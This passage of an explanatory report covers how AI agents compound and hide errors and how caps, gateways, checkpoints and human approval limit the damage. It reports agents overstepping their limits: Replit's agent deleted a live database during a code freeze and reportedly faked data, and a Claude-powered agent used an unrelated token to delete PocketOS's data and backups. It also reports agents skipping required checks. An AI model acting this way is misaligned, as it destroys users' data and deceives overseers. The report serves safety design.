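
When the agents did respond to a problem, they usually chose a new action but kept the false belief behind the old one, so the problem came back in another form. This also limits how much restoring a saved state can help. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state from just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for stopping, and a restored agent would have followed the same plan again.

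These figures need some caution because Claude did the annotation and nobody reran the tasks to see whether a restore would have worked. In 59% of the 88 runs where a comparison was possible, the origin Claude chose was within one step of the decisive mistake marked by people. The sample also includes only failures, so it leaves out any run in which an agent read the contrary evidence, corrected itself and succeeded. The study therefore can't measure how often agents ignore evidence or how often their repairs work. It does suggest that most of these failures were not due to a lack of evidence.

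### Silent failure

A failure is silent if the run ends without any sign that something went wrong. Rahman and colleagues count a failed run as silent if its last step was correct when judged on its own. By this measure, about 84% of failed software and terminal runs were silent.

The measure is generous because in roughly half of the silent failures, the annotators found no decisive mistake anywhere, so the last step automatically counted as correct. Among failed runs with an identified first mistake, roughly seven in ten still ended on a correct step. For example, the refund agent's final email may be correct, polite and accurate about the amount, even though the agent refunded the wrong order.

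*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct measure. Agents had to fill in a plan, such as a week of meals and venues, by finding and saving the correct entries. In 393 of the 1,074 runs that agents declared done (37%), the plan contained a wrong entry that the tool had confirmed as saved. The tool had indeed saved what the agent asked it to save, but its confirmation was no evidence that the entry was right.

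An agent can complete a task and still cause damage that the result doesn't show. Rahman and colleagues used language models to check all runs, including the solved ones, for unsafe actions. In one solved run, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room. Depending on which model judged, 3 to 14 of the roughly 1,150 solved runs contained an irreversible, destructive action.

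That is at most about 1.2%, but a success rate doesn't show it. The human annotations didn't help much either. Of the 65 unsafe actions that one judge flagged across all runs, 54% were at steps the annotators had marked as correct. An unsafe step doesn't always lead away from a solution, for example when an agent has to build a program on a full disk and deletes someone's experiment to make room.

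### Whether one mistake causes the next

Agents were more than ten times as likely to get a step wrong after a wrong step as after a correct one. In software work, they got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These numbers don't show that the earlier mistake caused the later one, because a wrong step is partly a sign of a hard task or a weak model, either of which makes mistakes more likely throughout the run. A correct step after a wrong one also doesn't mean that the agent has repaired anything, so the 60% rate of correct steps after a mistake in software work isn't an estimate of $r$.

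Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested for a causal effect with a task that requires no planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best model in the main test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

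Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They scored only whether the model added the new number correctly to the previous total, so an old mistake in the total didn't count against it. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text plausibly, and a plausible continuation of a record full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

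Larger models handled long records better but were still susceptible to self-conditioning. Models that reason at length before answering were not susceptible, possibly because their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers.

Later experiments confirm the effect but suggest that reasoning gives only partial protection. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a failed solution to a problem and told them to check it before writing their own. On hard problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the accuracy of the small open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18%, while Gemini 3 Pro's did not fall. On a similar set from 2025, GPT-5 lost about six percentage points and Gemini 3 Pro about four.

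Telling the models that the solution was wrong didn't remove the effect. In a number puzzle, their new solutions also resembled the failed one more closely than solutions written from scratch did. Reasoning may protect a model best when the model can ignore its earlier answers, as it could in the adding task, but an agent that has to repair its own work must read that work.

The effect also occurs when an agent acts in an environment. Wang, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Cost of Failure*, studied a small model, Qwen3-8B, in a text-based simulation of household chores. It completed 40% of chores when its record contained no failed actions, but only 7% when failed actions and their error messages took up at least 40% of the record. Harder chores could explain both the failed actions and the lower completion rate, so the researchers paused runs and inserted failed actions that had changed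 nothing in the simulated house. Success fell by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than after neutral insertions of the same length.

The gap of 33 points and the effect of two to four points aren't strictly comparable, because the worst natural runs contained many more failures than the one to three that the researchers inserted. Harder chores probably also account for part of the gap. Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when the researchers deleted the latest failed action from the record, and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they deleted the latest two. The deletions also made the record shorter, and the two results come from different sets of runs, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from removing the failures.

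### What makes a mistake recoverable

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between software and terminal work to feedback. In software work, tests check the code as the agent works. A failing test often points to the faulty line, and it passes once the agent has fixed the code. A terminal prints an error if a command fails, but many wrong commands run without one. The agent may suspect a problem without being able to tell whether its new attempt is any better.

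This explanation is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it because the two sets of tasks differ in more than feedback. The terminal tasks may be harder, and Rahman and colleagues didn't give the same task to agents with and without tests.

Pakhomov and colleagues provide better evidence that feedback matters. They paused runs at a chosen moment, changed the agent's record or the state of the database, and let another model continue. In a set of simulated everyday apps, they paused just after an agent had written to a database, and varied both whether the write had taken effect and what the agent's record showed.

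True messages about whether a write had taken effect led agents to complete more tasks than false ones did. When the write hadn't taken effect, agents completed 45% of tasks after a true message of failure and 28% after a false message of success. When it had, they completed 49% after a true message of success and 38% after a false message of failure. The messages also differed in wording, but the pattern held for most of the eight models tested.

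The planning task shows why it is risky to edit mistakes out of an agent's history. After an agent had saved a wrong entry, the researchers added a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value. The next model then got 66% of the next few unfinished entries right, compared with 51% when the note was the same length but contained no information. In other runs, they rewrote the record so that the agent appeared to have saved the correct value, but left the wrong one in the plan. The share of entries the model got right fell from 50% to 44%. Although the model could read the correct value in the record, it had little reason to return to an entry that appeared finished.

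Software that shortens long histories, or hands a task from one agent to another, can turn a recoverable mistake into a silent failure by removing the record of the mistake. It should keep that record until the mistake is fixed.

The refund agent usually gets poor feedback. The payment tool returns the same confirmation for the March order as for the October one, and the customer's complaint arrives long after the run has ended. The shop could raise $r$ by having the tool show the purchase date next to the customer's description of the fault before it pays, so that any mismatch appears while the agent can still act on it.

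### Finding the first mistake

Another model might find the mistakes that agents often fail to act on themselves. Rahman and colleagues tested this with TRAVERSE, a collection of 1,423 of their labelled runs. Six leading models from earlier in 2026 read the runs and tried to name the step with the first mistake. The best score was 27% on failed software runs and 32% on failed terminal runs. The best models came within three steps of the mistake about half the time. On the much shorter biology runs, the best model found the exact step 63% of the time.

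The models were better at telling whether a run contained a mistake at all, but they made different kinds of errors. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of the flawed ones, but 39% of the runs it flagged had no mistake. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the flawed runs.

Rahman and colleagues then trained a much smaller model, Scout, for this one job. It has 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. They first trained it on written explanations of the human labels for 1,904 runs, and then on its own attempts, rewarding those that matched the labels.

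Because most steps are correct, the reward had to discourage Scout from calling every step correct. Averaging Scout's accuracy on correct steps and on wrong steps would have given that strategy half marks. The researchers multiplied the two accuracies instead, so that strategy scored zero on the steps of a flawed run. On runs it had not seen in training, Scout found the first mistake more accurately than the leading models did.

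Scout also improved results when it chose the best of several attempts at the same task. On 89 terminal tasks, the attempts it chose succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by the best agent, a gain of about seven tasks. On 500 software tasks, the improvement was smaller, from 76.8% for the best single agent to 78.0% with Scout.

Choosing among finished attempts only works if the extra attempts do no harm. That is true of writing a program, where unused versions can be discarded, but not of issuing refunds, where every attempt pays out money. For irreversible work, a model like Scout would have to flag problems during the run. Rahman and colleagues propose this but tested Scout only on finished runs.

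### Where long tasks break

If errors spread within a run, agents might collapse at some point as tasks grow longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, looked for such a point with a benchmark called HORIZON. They measured a task's length by the fewest actions an ideal agent would need, so that a short task didn't count as long because an agent took unnecessary steps. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together, and collected more than 3,100 runs on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots.

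As tasks grew longer, success rates generally fell slowly at first and then sharply. The sharp drop came early on websites and later in operating systems and databases, while robots did badly after even small extensions. If each added part of a task had carried the same risk of failure, success rates would have fallen most at the beginning, so the risk must have increased with each part.

A language model sorted the failures by cause, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 40. Bad plans and forgotten instructions became more prominent as tasks grew. In one case, an agent moving a database deleted the backup before it had finished copying the data, so it had no backup to restore when the move failed. The tests used GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, so the exact breaking points are out of date.

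These findings don't necessarily contradict Ord's conclusion that the hazard rate falls as tasks get longer, because a hazard rate counts only the moment at which a task fails. Once the refund agent has irreversibly paid the wrong customer, further mistakes in the same run don't add to the hazard rate. The high error rate after a mistake describes runs that already contain one, many of which have already failed.

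The three-state model can't produce a falling hazard rate for a single kind of task. All runs start clean, so the hazard rate begins at zero and rises as some runs become contaminated. With $q = 0.02$ and $b = r = 0.05$, it levels off at about 0.9% per step.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the average failure rate fall as runs continue, and differences in feedback are enough to create such a mixture. If $r$ is 0.45 for the half of tasks with good feedback and 0.05 for the other half, the average failure rate falls from 0.6% per clean step at the start to 0.27% after 300 clean steps, because by then 92% of the surviving runs have good feedback. A mistake is still as likely to lead to further mistakes as it was at the start.

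Differences between tasks in how easily an agent can recover may also explain why HORIZON shows a collapse while METR's data show a falling hazard rate. METR's long tasks are different tasks from its short ones, and they vary widely in this respect. For HORIZON, Wang, Bai and colleagues made the same tasks longer, which leaves less room for such differences.

The error rate after a mistake is more useful to someone supervising a single run. A visible mistake is a good reason to check the agent's work immediately, before it acts on the error.

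## Limiting what an agent may do without a check

A supervisor can correct a visible mistake only if there is enough time. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted a company's database and its backups in nine seconds. Limits don't depend on anyone watching, because people set them before the run starts.

### What bounded autonomy limits

An agent has bounded autonomy if it can act on its own only within certain limits. For the refund agent, these could apply to four things:

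- **Actions.** The agent can look up orders and pay refunds, but it can't change prices.
- **Data and money within reach.** It sees only the current customer's orders and pays from an account that holds £2,000.
- **Length of an unchecked run.** The harness stops it after 20 steps.
- **Irreversible effects.** The payment system holds each refund for a day before the money leaves.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe such limits as an "autonomy envelope" in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*. The envelope sets a level of autonomy, the permitted actions and tools, and the maximum run before the next checkpoint. It can shrink when conditions get worse. In their example, a care robot must skip a room where a clinical procedure is under way and drive slowly through a dim corridor. A shop could likewise lower its payment limit when its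 order database is out of date.

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat autonomy as something developers choose, whatever the agent's capability. They use "autonomy" only for how far an agent works without its user, and "agency" for its capacity to act, which depends on its tools. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. An agent whose only tool is a calculator may run all day without supervision, but it has little agency and can do little harm. Bounded autonomy restricts both agency and autonomy in this narrow sense.

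A limit also differs from an instruction because it is ordinary code outside the model, which can reject a refund of £201 whatever the model writes. The instruction "Never refund more than £200" is text that the model reads along with everything else and may overlook or misapply.

### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define five levels of autonomy by the role that the user plays. Applied to the refund agent, they look like this:

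| Level | User's role | How the refund agent works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | An employee handles the complaint and asks the agent to find an order or draft an email. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The employee and the agent share the work, and the employee can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work but asks for the employee's views, for example on whether a photo shows a crack. |
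| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it gets stuck or needs a yes or no, for example before a large payment. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent decides everything. The employee can read the log and press an emergency off switch. |

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts these levels and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones. But the level alone doesn't determine how much damage an agent can do. A level 5 agent that can only read orders can't lose any money, while a level 4 agent can empty the account if an employee clicks "yes" by mistake. Feng and colleagues similarly argue that an agent that earns money and needs a single click of approval is about as risky as one that needs none, if the user is likely to click.

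A new tool can also change what a level means in practice. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that would state the highest level at which an agent may operate and would lapse whenever the agent's tools or environment changed.

### Capping the loss

The shop can lower its expected loss by making errors rarer, which requires a better agent and evidence that it is better. It can also reduce the amount it loses on each error, which may take only one line of code.

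Take the £50,000 refund that results when the agent enters an order number as the amount. The shop doesn't know how often this will happen. Even if 1,000 refunds go through without this error, its true rate could easily be one in 1,000, since an agent with that rate would produce such a clean record 37% of the time. The expected loss per refund depends heavily on the unknown rate, unless the shop caps each payment:

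| Chance of the error per refund | Expected loss without a cap | Expected loss with a £200 cap, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | £50 | 20p |
| 1 in 10,000 | £5 | 2p |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50p | 0.2p |

The shop is still just as uncertain about the error rate, but with a cap the uncertainty hardly matters.

The cap also costs money. If 2% of genuine refunds exceed £200, and an employee has to handle each of these at a cost of £3, the cap costs an average of 6p per refund. It saves at least £49,800 each time it blocks the error, so it saves more than it costs if the error occurs more than about once in 830,000 refunds. The shop only has to judge whether the error could plausibly be that common, not measure its rate, and for a new agent it clearly could be.

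A cap on single payments doesn't stop repeated ones. An agent that retries a £200 payment 500 times because the tool keeps timing out could pay out £100,000. Adding a daily cap of £2,000 would limit each day's loss to that amount, however many errors the agent makes.

Neither cap stops the agent from refunding £40 for the wrong kettle, but the errors that get through are small enough that the shop can learn from experience how common they are. The case for caps is strongest when errors are rare and very costly, because waiting to observe them would be ruinous. Caps also work only on losses that someone can measure and block, so a cap on payments would not prevent a rude email.

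### Checkpoints with a perfect check

Limiting the length of an unchecked run can save work as well as prevent losses. Suppose a task has $N$ steps and the agent gets each one right with probability $p$. After every $k$ steps, a check finds any error, and the agent then returns to the last saved state and repeats those $k$ steps. A block of $k$ steps is free of errors with probability $p^k$, so the agent needs $1/p^k$ attempts at each block on average. Over all $N/k$ blocks, the expected number of steps is

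$$E = \frac{N}{k}\cdot\frac{k}{p^k} = \frac{N}{p^k}$$

For a 100-step task at 99% per step:

| Steps between checks | Average steps to finish |
|---|---|
| 100 (start again after each failed attempt) | 273 |
| 50 | 165 |
| 10 | 111 |
| 1 | 101 |

The difference grows quickly with the length of the task. A 500-step task would take about 76,000 steps on average with a check only at the end, but 553 with a check every ten steps. The agent is equally error-prone in both cases, but with frequent checks the expected work grows only in proportion to the length of the task.

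Checks take effort too, so the shortest interval isn't always the best. If each check takes as much effort as five steps, the best interval for the 100-step task is about 20 steps. The task and its checks then take as much effort as 153 steps, compared with 166 for checks every ten steps and 287 for a single check at the end.

This arithmetic assumes that the agent can undo everything since the last check. The refund agent can safely search for the order, read the policy and choose an amount before a check, but it must wait for the check before paying.

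It also assumes that each new attempt has the same chance of success. Agents fail some tasks every time, and an agent that can't complete a block will repeat it forever. The harness therefore needs a limit on retries, after which it passes the task to a person. Real checks also miss errors, which makes the true savings smaller.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software forum SaaStr, was testing Replit's AI agent, which builds software for customers. According to The Greek Courier (2025), he was nine days into the test and had declared a "code freeze", meaning that nothing should change. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Its instructions also included "always show all proposed changes before implementing" (SFist, 2025).

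According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin recovered it manually. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an entry in a register of AI incidents, lists the data loss as permanent. Fortune's account is more specific and more likely to be right. The OECD entry adds that the agent made up data to cover its mistake.

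The code freeze was only an instruction, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, "to prevent this categorically", as Tom's Hardware quotes him. Replit also improved its system for restoring data and introduced a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation limits what the agent can do, because an agent working on a test copy can't delete the live data by mistake.

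The April 2026 incident involved PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding tool Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when its login details did not match, according to the AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026). It decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

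To do this, the agent searched for an access token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. Crane, quoted in The Daily WTF, had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know that it could also be used to delete live data. Railway's system required no confirmation and kept the backups on the same volume as the data, so one command deleted both, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*.

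The outage lasted about 30 hours. Rental businesses had to reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, according to Particle News. The agent had explicit rules against destructive actions without approval, and it later wrote that it had broken them and guessed instead of checking. The model generated that explanation just as it generates any other text, so it is weak evidence of why the agent acted that way.

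Railway eventually restored the data, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports. According to a daily.dev summary of Railway's own account, deletions through Railway's website already took effect only after 48 hours, and the main fix was to extend this delay to deletion commands from programs.

Several limits could have prevented the loss without a better model. With a token that worked only for web domains, the agent couldn't have deleted the volume. Backups stored separately would have survived. Nobody could have intervened within nine seconds, but a 48-hour delay would have left time to cancel the deletion.

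### How often agents break rules in a prompt

These two cases, known mostly from the customers' own accounts, don't show how often agents ignore instructions. *Measuring Bounded Autonomy for an LLM Decomposition Planner* (Pandey and Küpper, 2026) measures this on a test version of a 5G core, the part of a mobile network that registers phones and sets up their data connections.

A language model read measurements of the network's load, named the situation and chose which of four small programs, called handlers, to activate. In each situation, the model could activate only certain handlers. During a surge in phone registrations, for example, it could activate only the one that observes registrations.

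When the rules were in the prompt but nothing enforced them, two models broke them in 13 of 44 ordinary calls and in none of 24 calls with deliberately extreme inputs. Pandey and Küpper suggest that the models treated extreme inputs as anomalies and responded cautiously. Most of the violations came from plausible borderline cases, so a shop that tests its agent only with extreme requests could miss the errors the agent makes on ordinary ones.

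In all 13 violations, the situation and the handlers were each valid, but their combination was not. The researchers' first output format listed the permitted values for each field separately, so it would have caught none of them. A second format listed the permitted handlers for each situation, which made such combinations impossible. The refund agent needs the same kind of rule, because £300 may be a permitted amount and the kettle a valid order, but the kettle cost only £40.

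Violations were rarer on live measurements. Without enforcement, the model broke a rule in one of 20 calls, with a 95% confidence interval from near zero to 25%. With enforcement, all 33 plans that the model produced in the main live test followed the rules without correction, so the limits changed none of them and served only as a safeguard against possible violations.

A correctly formatted plan can still be wrong. When the researchers fed the model corrupted measurements, such as negative counts, all 30 of its plans had a valid format, but six activated handlers without good reason. These mistakes did no harm because the test system never changed the network.

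### Enforcing limits outside the model

The harness is a natural place for limits, because it runs every action that the model requests. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, the Amazon Web Services engineer Marc Brooker argues for a strict layer of control outside the agent. Training and careful prompts make an agent more useful, but they can't provide firm guarantees, because people want agents for their flexibility.

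In Brooker's design, the agent runs on an isolated machine that can send data only to a gateway. The gateway holds the tools and checks every call against a written policy. Brooker's example permits the refund tool only for amounts under $500. Brooker also gives a better policy, which allows one refund per order and never more than the purchase price. With that policy, a shop could work out its maximum loss on every order, even if a malicious email misled the model. Brooker works on Amazon's products of this kind, so has a stake in the idea, but the reasoning applies equally to a gateway that a shop builds itself.

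A gateway controls only what passes through it. An agent that finds a password and connects to the bank directly can bypass the policy, so Brooker also blocks all other network traffic. The security principle of least privilege addresses the same problem by giving each program only the rights its task requires. PocketOS's token violated this principle. What each tool can do also needs to be limited, since a tool called "update address" does little to restrict an agent if it can also delete customers.

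Ordinary programs contain mistakes too, so the code that enforces a limit may fail. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, used mathematical proof to rule out some of these failures in PocketFlow, a small program for running agents. They wrote its main loop in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The proof works as follows:

1. The model appears in the proof as a procedure that can return any action in the agent's vocabulary. The proof therefore makes no assumption that the model is competent or well-meaning.
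2. A simplified version of the loop follows three rules. It reads files only inside one folder, calls only tools on a list, and stops at a maximum number of steps. Dafny checks that no sequence of actions can break these rules.
3. Dafny then checks that the detailed loop starts in a state that matches the simplified one, and that each of its steps matches a permitted step there. It follows that the detailed loop can't break the rules either.

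Finally, Dafny translates the loop into Python for execution. The guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable, because it covers every action a model could choose.

But the proof covers only actions that pass through the loop. It does not cover an agent that could reach the network in some other way, or faults in Python, the operating system or the hardware, so Moon and Varshney also recommend running the agent in an isolated environment. The guarantee also depends on how narrow the tools are. If the list includes a tool that runs any command, the proof shows only that the agent used a permitted tool.

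The rules themselves can be wrong or have no effect. Moon and Varshney had language models write the formal rules and proofs. In one test, the model left a record blank because the template didn't suit the agent. A rule about every item in that record was then true only because the record had no items. The rule protected nothing, but Dafny and three additional quality checks accepted the proof.

For the refund agent, a proof of this kind could show that the loop never sends a payment above £200, but not that the customer was entitled to the refund.

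### Holding an agent to one step at a time

The tightest limit on the length of a run is a single step. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, tested this limit with standard operating procedures, the written instructions businesses use for tasks such as classifying dangerous goods. The model received either the whole procedure at the start or one step at a time from a server. The server waited for the model to report what it had done before releasing the next step, but didn't check whether the work was right. The main study covered 15,475 attempts by four open models in 13 kinds of work.

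When the models could see the whole procedure, they sometimes gave the right answer without doing the prescribed checks. Schabert and Peters put a right answer in this category if the model had called fewer than half of the tools the case required. Such answers made up 2.1–4.5% of all attempts, depending on the model, and 31–49% of the right answers when the task was to vet business customers. An ordinary accuracy score would count them all as successes.

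Releasing one step at a time reduced the overall share to 0.2–0.3%. The design guarantees part of this reduction, because the model has to report on one step before it sees the next. The improvement also depends on the standard. When Schabert and Peters counted a procedure as followed only if the model used every expected tool, instead of half of them, two of the three larger models followed the procedures slightly less often with the step-by-step method than without it.

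The three larger models lost 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points of accuracy, but much of this loss was right answers reached without the checks. If only right answers reached with the checks count, their changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 2.9, and only the largest loss was statistically significant. The smallest model, Ministral 3 8B, gained 6.5 points on this measure because it had often lost track of the full procedure.

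How much this loss matters depends on what the checks are for. In vetting business customers, DeepSeek V3.2 gave 73 right answers out of 90 with the full procedure, but reached 36 of them without doing the checks. With the step-by-step method, it gave 35 right answers and did the checks for all of them. A bank that must show a regulator how it vetted each customer would lose almost nothing by switching to the step-by-step method, since it couldn't have used the 36 answers reached without the checks, but a business that cares only about the answer would lose about half of its correct results.

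Agents also did worse when a procedure branched and they needed to look ahead. With the checks, average accuracy fell by 21.6 points in classifying videos and by 14 points in one of two tasks on detecting abuse of referral schemes. The step-by-step method cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much and took more than twice as long.

A confined agent also follows a faulty procedure more closely. In a warehouse task that the researchers excluded from the main results, a barcode tool disagreed with the official answers in 62 of 150 cases. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 57% with the full procedure because it ignored the tool and read the answer from the input data. It scored 45% when it was confined and followed the steps. Confinement also made the fault visible, because the researchers found it by reading the step-by-step records.

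### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

Some researchers want to limit which agents people build. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, rank agents by how much the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between paths, calls tools and decides when to continue. A fully autonomous agent writes and runs its own code beyond any constraints people set in advance.

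Mitchell and colleagues argue that the risk to people grows with the control they give up. Up to the fourth of their five levels of autonomy, developers decide which code an agent can use, so they can block dangerous functions such as communication with outsiders. An agent that creates its own code may get around such a block in a way nobody foresaw. They also point to a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. People discovered the error by comparing different warning systems. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy that would justify such risks, and they favour agents that leave people some control.

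Their definition of a fully autonomous agent has two conditions: the agent writes and runs new code, and it does so "beyond predefined constraints". An agent can meet the first without meeting the second. Coding agents write and run new code every day, often on isolated machines with no access to live data. If a gateway limits what the code can reach, the agent remains bounded, whatever code it writes. The argument is therefore much stronger against agents without enforceable limits than against agents that write code.

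One objection to such limits is that they sacrifice benefits. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of a level 5 agent may usually outweigh its benefits, except in two cases. The first is when the material is too complex for people to follow, so a person's involvement may make the result worse. The second is when the agent runs in a closed simulation and can't affect the outside world. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently cautious safety layer could block every action, and leave open how to weigh safety against usefulness.

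Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a setting that lets the company's coding agent work for longer without manual approval. Business customers who adopted it submitted about 25% more code changes. These customers chose the setting themselves, so they may have differed from the others in other ways, and more changes don't necessarily mean more useful work. Even so, the increase is some evidence that frequent interruptions noticeably slow work down.

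People also switch off limits that get in their way. In an earlier Anthropic study of the same agent, new users let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. The share rose to more than 40% among users with about 750 sessions, Resilient Cyber reports. Some of this may reflect justified trust, since experienced users know better which tasks are safe. But a plan is weaker if it relies on users to keep a limit in place.

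This objection is stronger against frequent requests for approval than against limits in general. A spending cap, a narrow access token or a 48-hour delay on deletions rarely interrupts anyone while the work is going well, so users have little reason to remove it, and Crane would have gained nothing by switching off the delay.

A harder problem is that permitted actions can cause harm in combination, as Mitchell and colleagues point out. The refund agent needs to read customers' addresses and send emails, but together these permissions let it email one customer's address to another. To prevent this, the harness could require that once the agent opens a customer's record, it emails only that customer until the run ends.

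But someone has to think of that rule in advance, and with only ten tools there are 100,000 possible sequences of five calls. A daily cap on payments works for all of them, including those nobody imagined, because it limits the total sent regardless of how the agent came to send it. Private information has no comparable total to cap, since a single email can do the damage.

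## Human approval and how well it works

Where no cap can prevent the harm, as with private information, the shop can have an employee check the agent's work. The protection depends on when the employee looks, what they know and how many harmless actions they have to read.

### Four ways to involve a person

An employee can approve each action before it runs, approve a plan before the work starts, watch the run and interrupt it, or review the work afterwards. Each arrangement assumes something different about the employee:

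| Form | Time | Knowledge | View of the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | Enough to judge every request while the agent waits | What each action will do | The request shows the action's effects as well as its wording |
| Approving a plan | A few minutes at the start | Which steps the task needs and which are risky | What is true at the start still holds when the agent acts |
| Watching | Unbroken attention and fast reactions | What a normal run looks like | Trouble becomes visible before it does permanent harm |
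| Reviewing afterwards | Any time before the harm becomes permanent | What a correct result looks like | The records are complete |

Approving an agent's plan catches a misunderstood task but not a slip in carrying it out. An employee can rightly approve the refund agent's plan to find the customer's kettle order, check the policy and pay, and the agent can still pick the March order by mistake. Watching the work would not have saved PocketOS's database, which an agent deleted in nine seconds. Reviewing the ledger on Friday works for payments the bank can still recall, but not for sent emails.

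Developers often combine these forms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes how this works in Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites. The user confirms actions with real-world consequences and must actively supervise the agent on sensitive sites such as email. The agent also declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back to a person, who can change its details before it runs. An employee who spots the wrong order number in a proposed refund could correct it instead of refusing the refund.

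### Why most stopped actions are harmless

Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions but wrongly stops 2% of good ones. Out of 100,000 actions, the reviewer would make these decisions:

| | Harmful actions | Good actions |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 90 | 1,998 |
| Allowed | 10 | 97,902 |

The reviewer stops about 22 good actions for each harmful one, so only 4% of the stops are justified. To stop no more good actions than harmful ones, the reviewer would have to wrongly stop fewer than one good action in 1,000. At ten seconds per action, the reviewer reads for about three hours to catch one harmful action.

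This wears down attention. Each mistaken stop delays the work and gives the reviewer another reason to think their doubts are usually unfounded. A manager who judged reviewers by speed and accuracy would prefer someone who approves everything without reading, because that person works much faster and makes the right decision 99.9% of the time, compared with 98% for the careful reviewer.

People also get worse at finding things when they are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises experiments by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Trained radiologists and airport security staff show the same effect, and according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, it has proved hard to reduce. Reading an agent's commands differs from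 searching an image, so these figures may not apply. But they are a reason to doubt that a reviewer could keep catching 90% of harmful actions when only one in 1,000 is harmful.

This problem gets worse as agents improve. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful, the same reviewer stops 222 good actions for each harmful one. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects this to what Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a system does more by itself, its operators practise less and know less about its current state, so they are less prepared when they have to step in.

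*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats human attention as limited. A guard that asks a person to approve 500 actions a day may be less safe than one that asks for five, because each request makes the person more likely to approve the next without thinking. This result comes from a model of tired reviewers, not from a study of people.

### Automation bias

Psychologists studied a related problem, automation bias, in aviation long before language models. It is the tendency to follow a computer's advice despite contrary evidence, or to overlook a problem because the computer hasn't flagged it. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, according to Aviation Today's *safety in avionics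 blindly following the computer* (2000). Those who had only their instruments did better than those who also had the computer, which was very reliable but not perfect.

Experts are susceptible to automation bias too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. An earlier review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

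Computer advice can still be useful even if some of it is wrong. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which correct computer alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%. If prescribers would make errors equally often in both situations without alerts, such alerts reduce errors overall when more than about 60% of them are correct.

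An agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 easily meets that standard. But the shop would get the benefit of those 999 correct actions even without an approver. The approver is there to catch the one wrong action, and automation bias makes them more likely to approve it.

### Experiments on people who review agents

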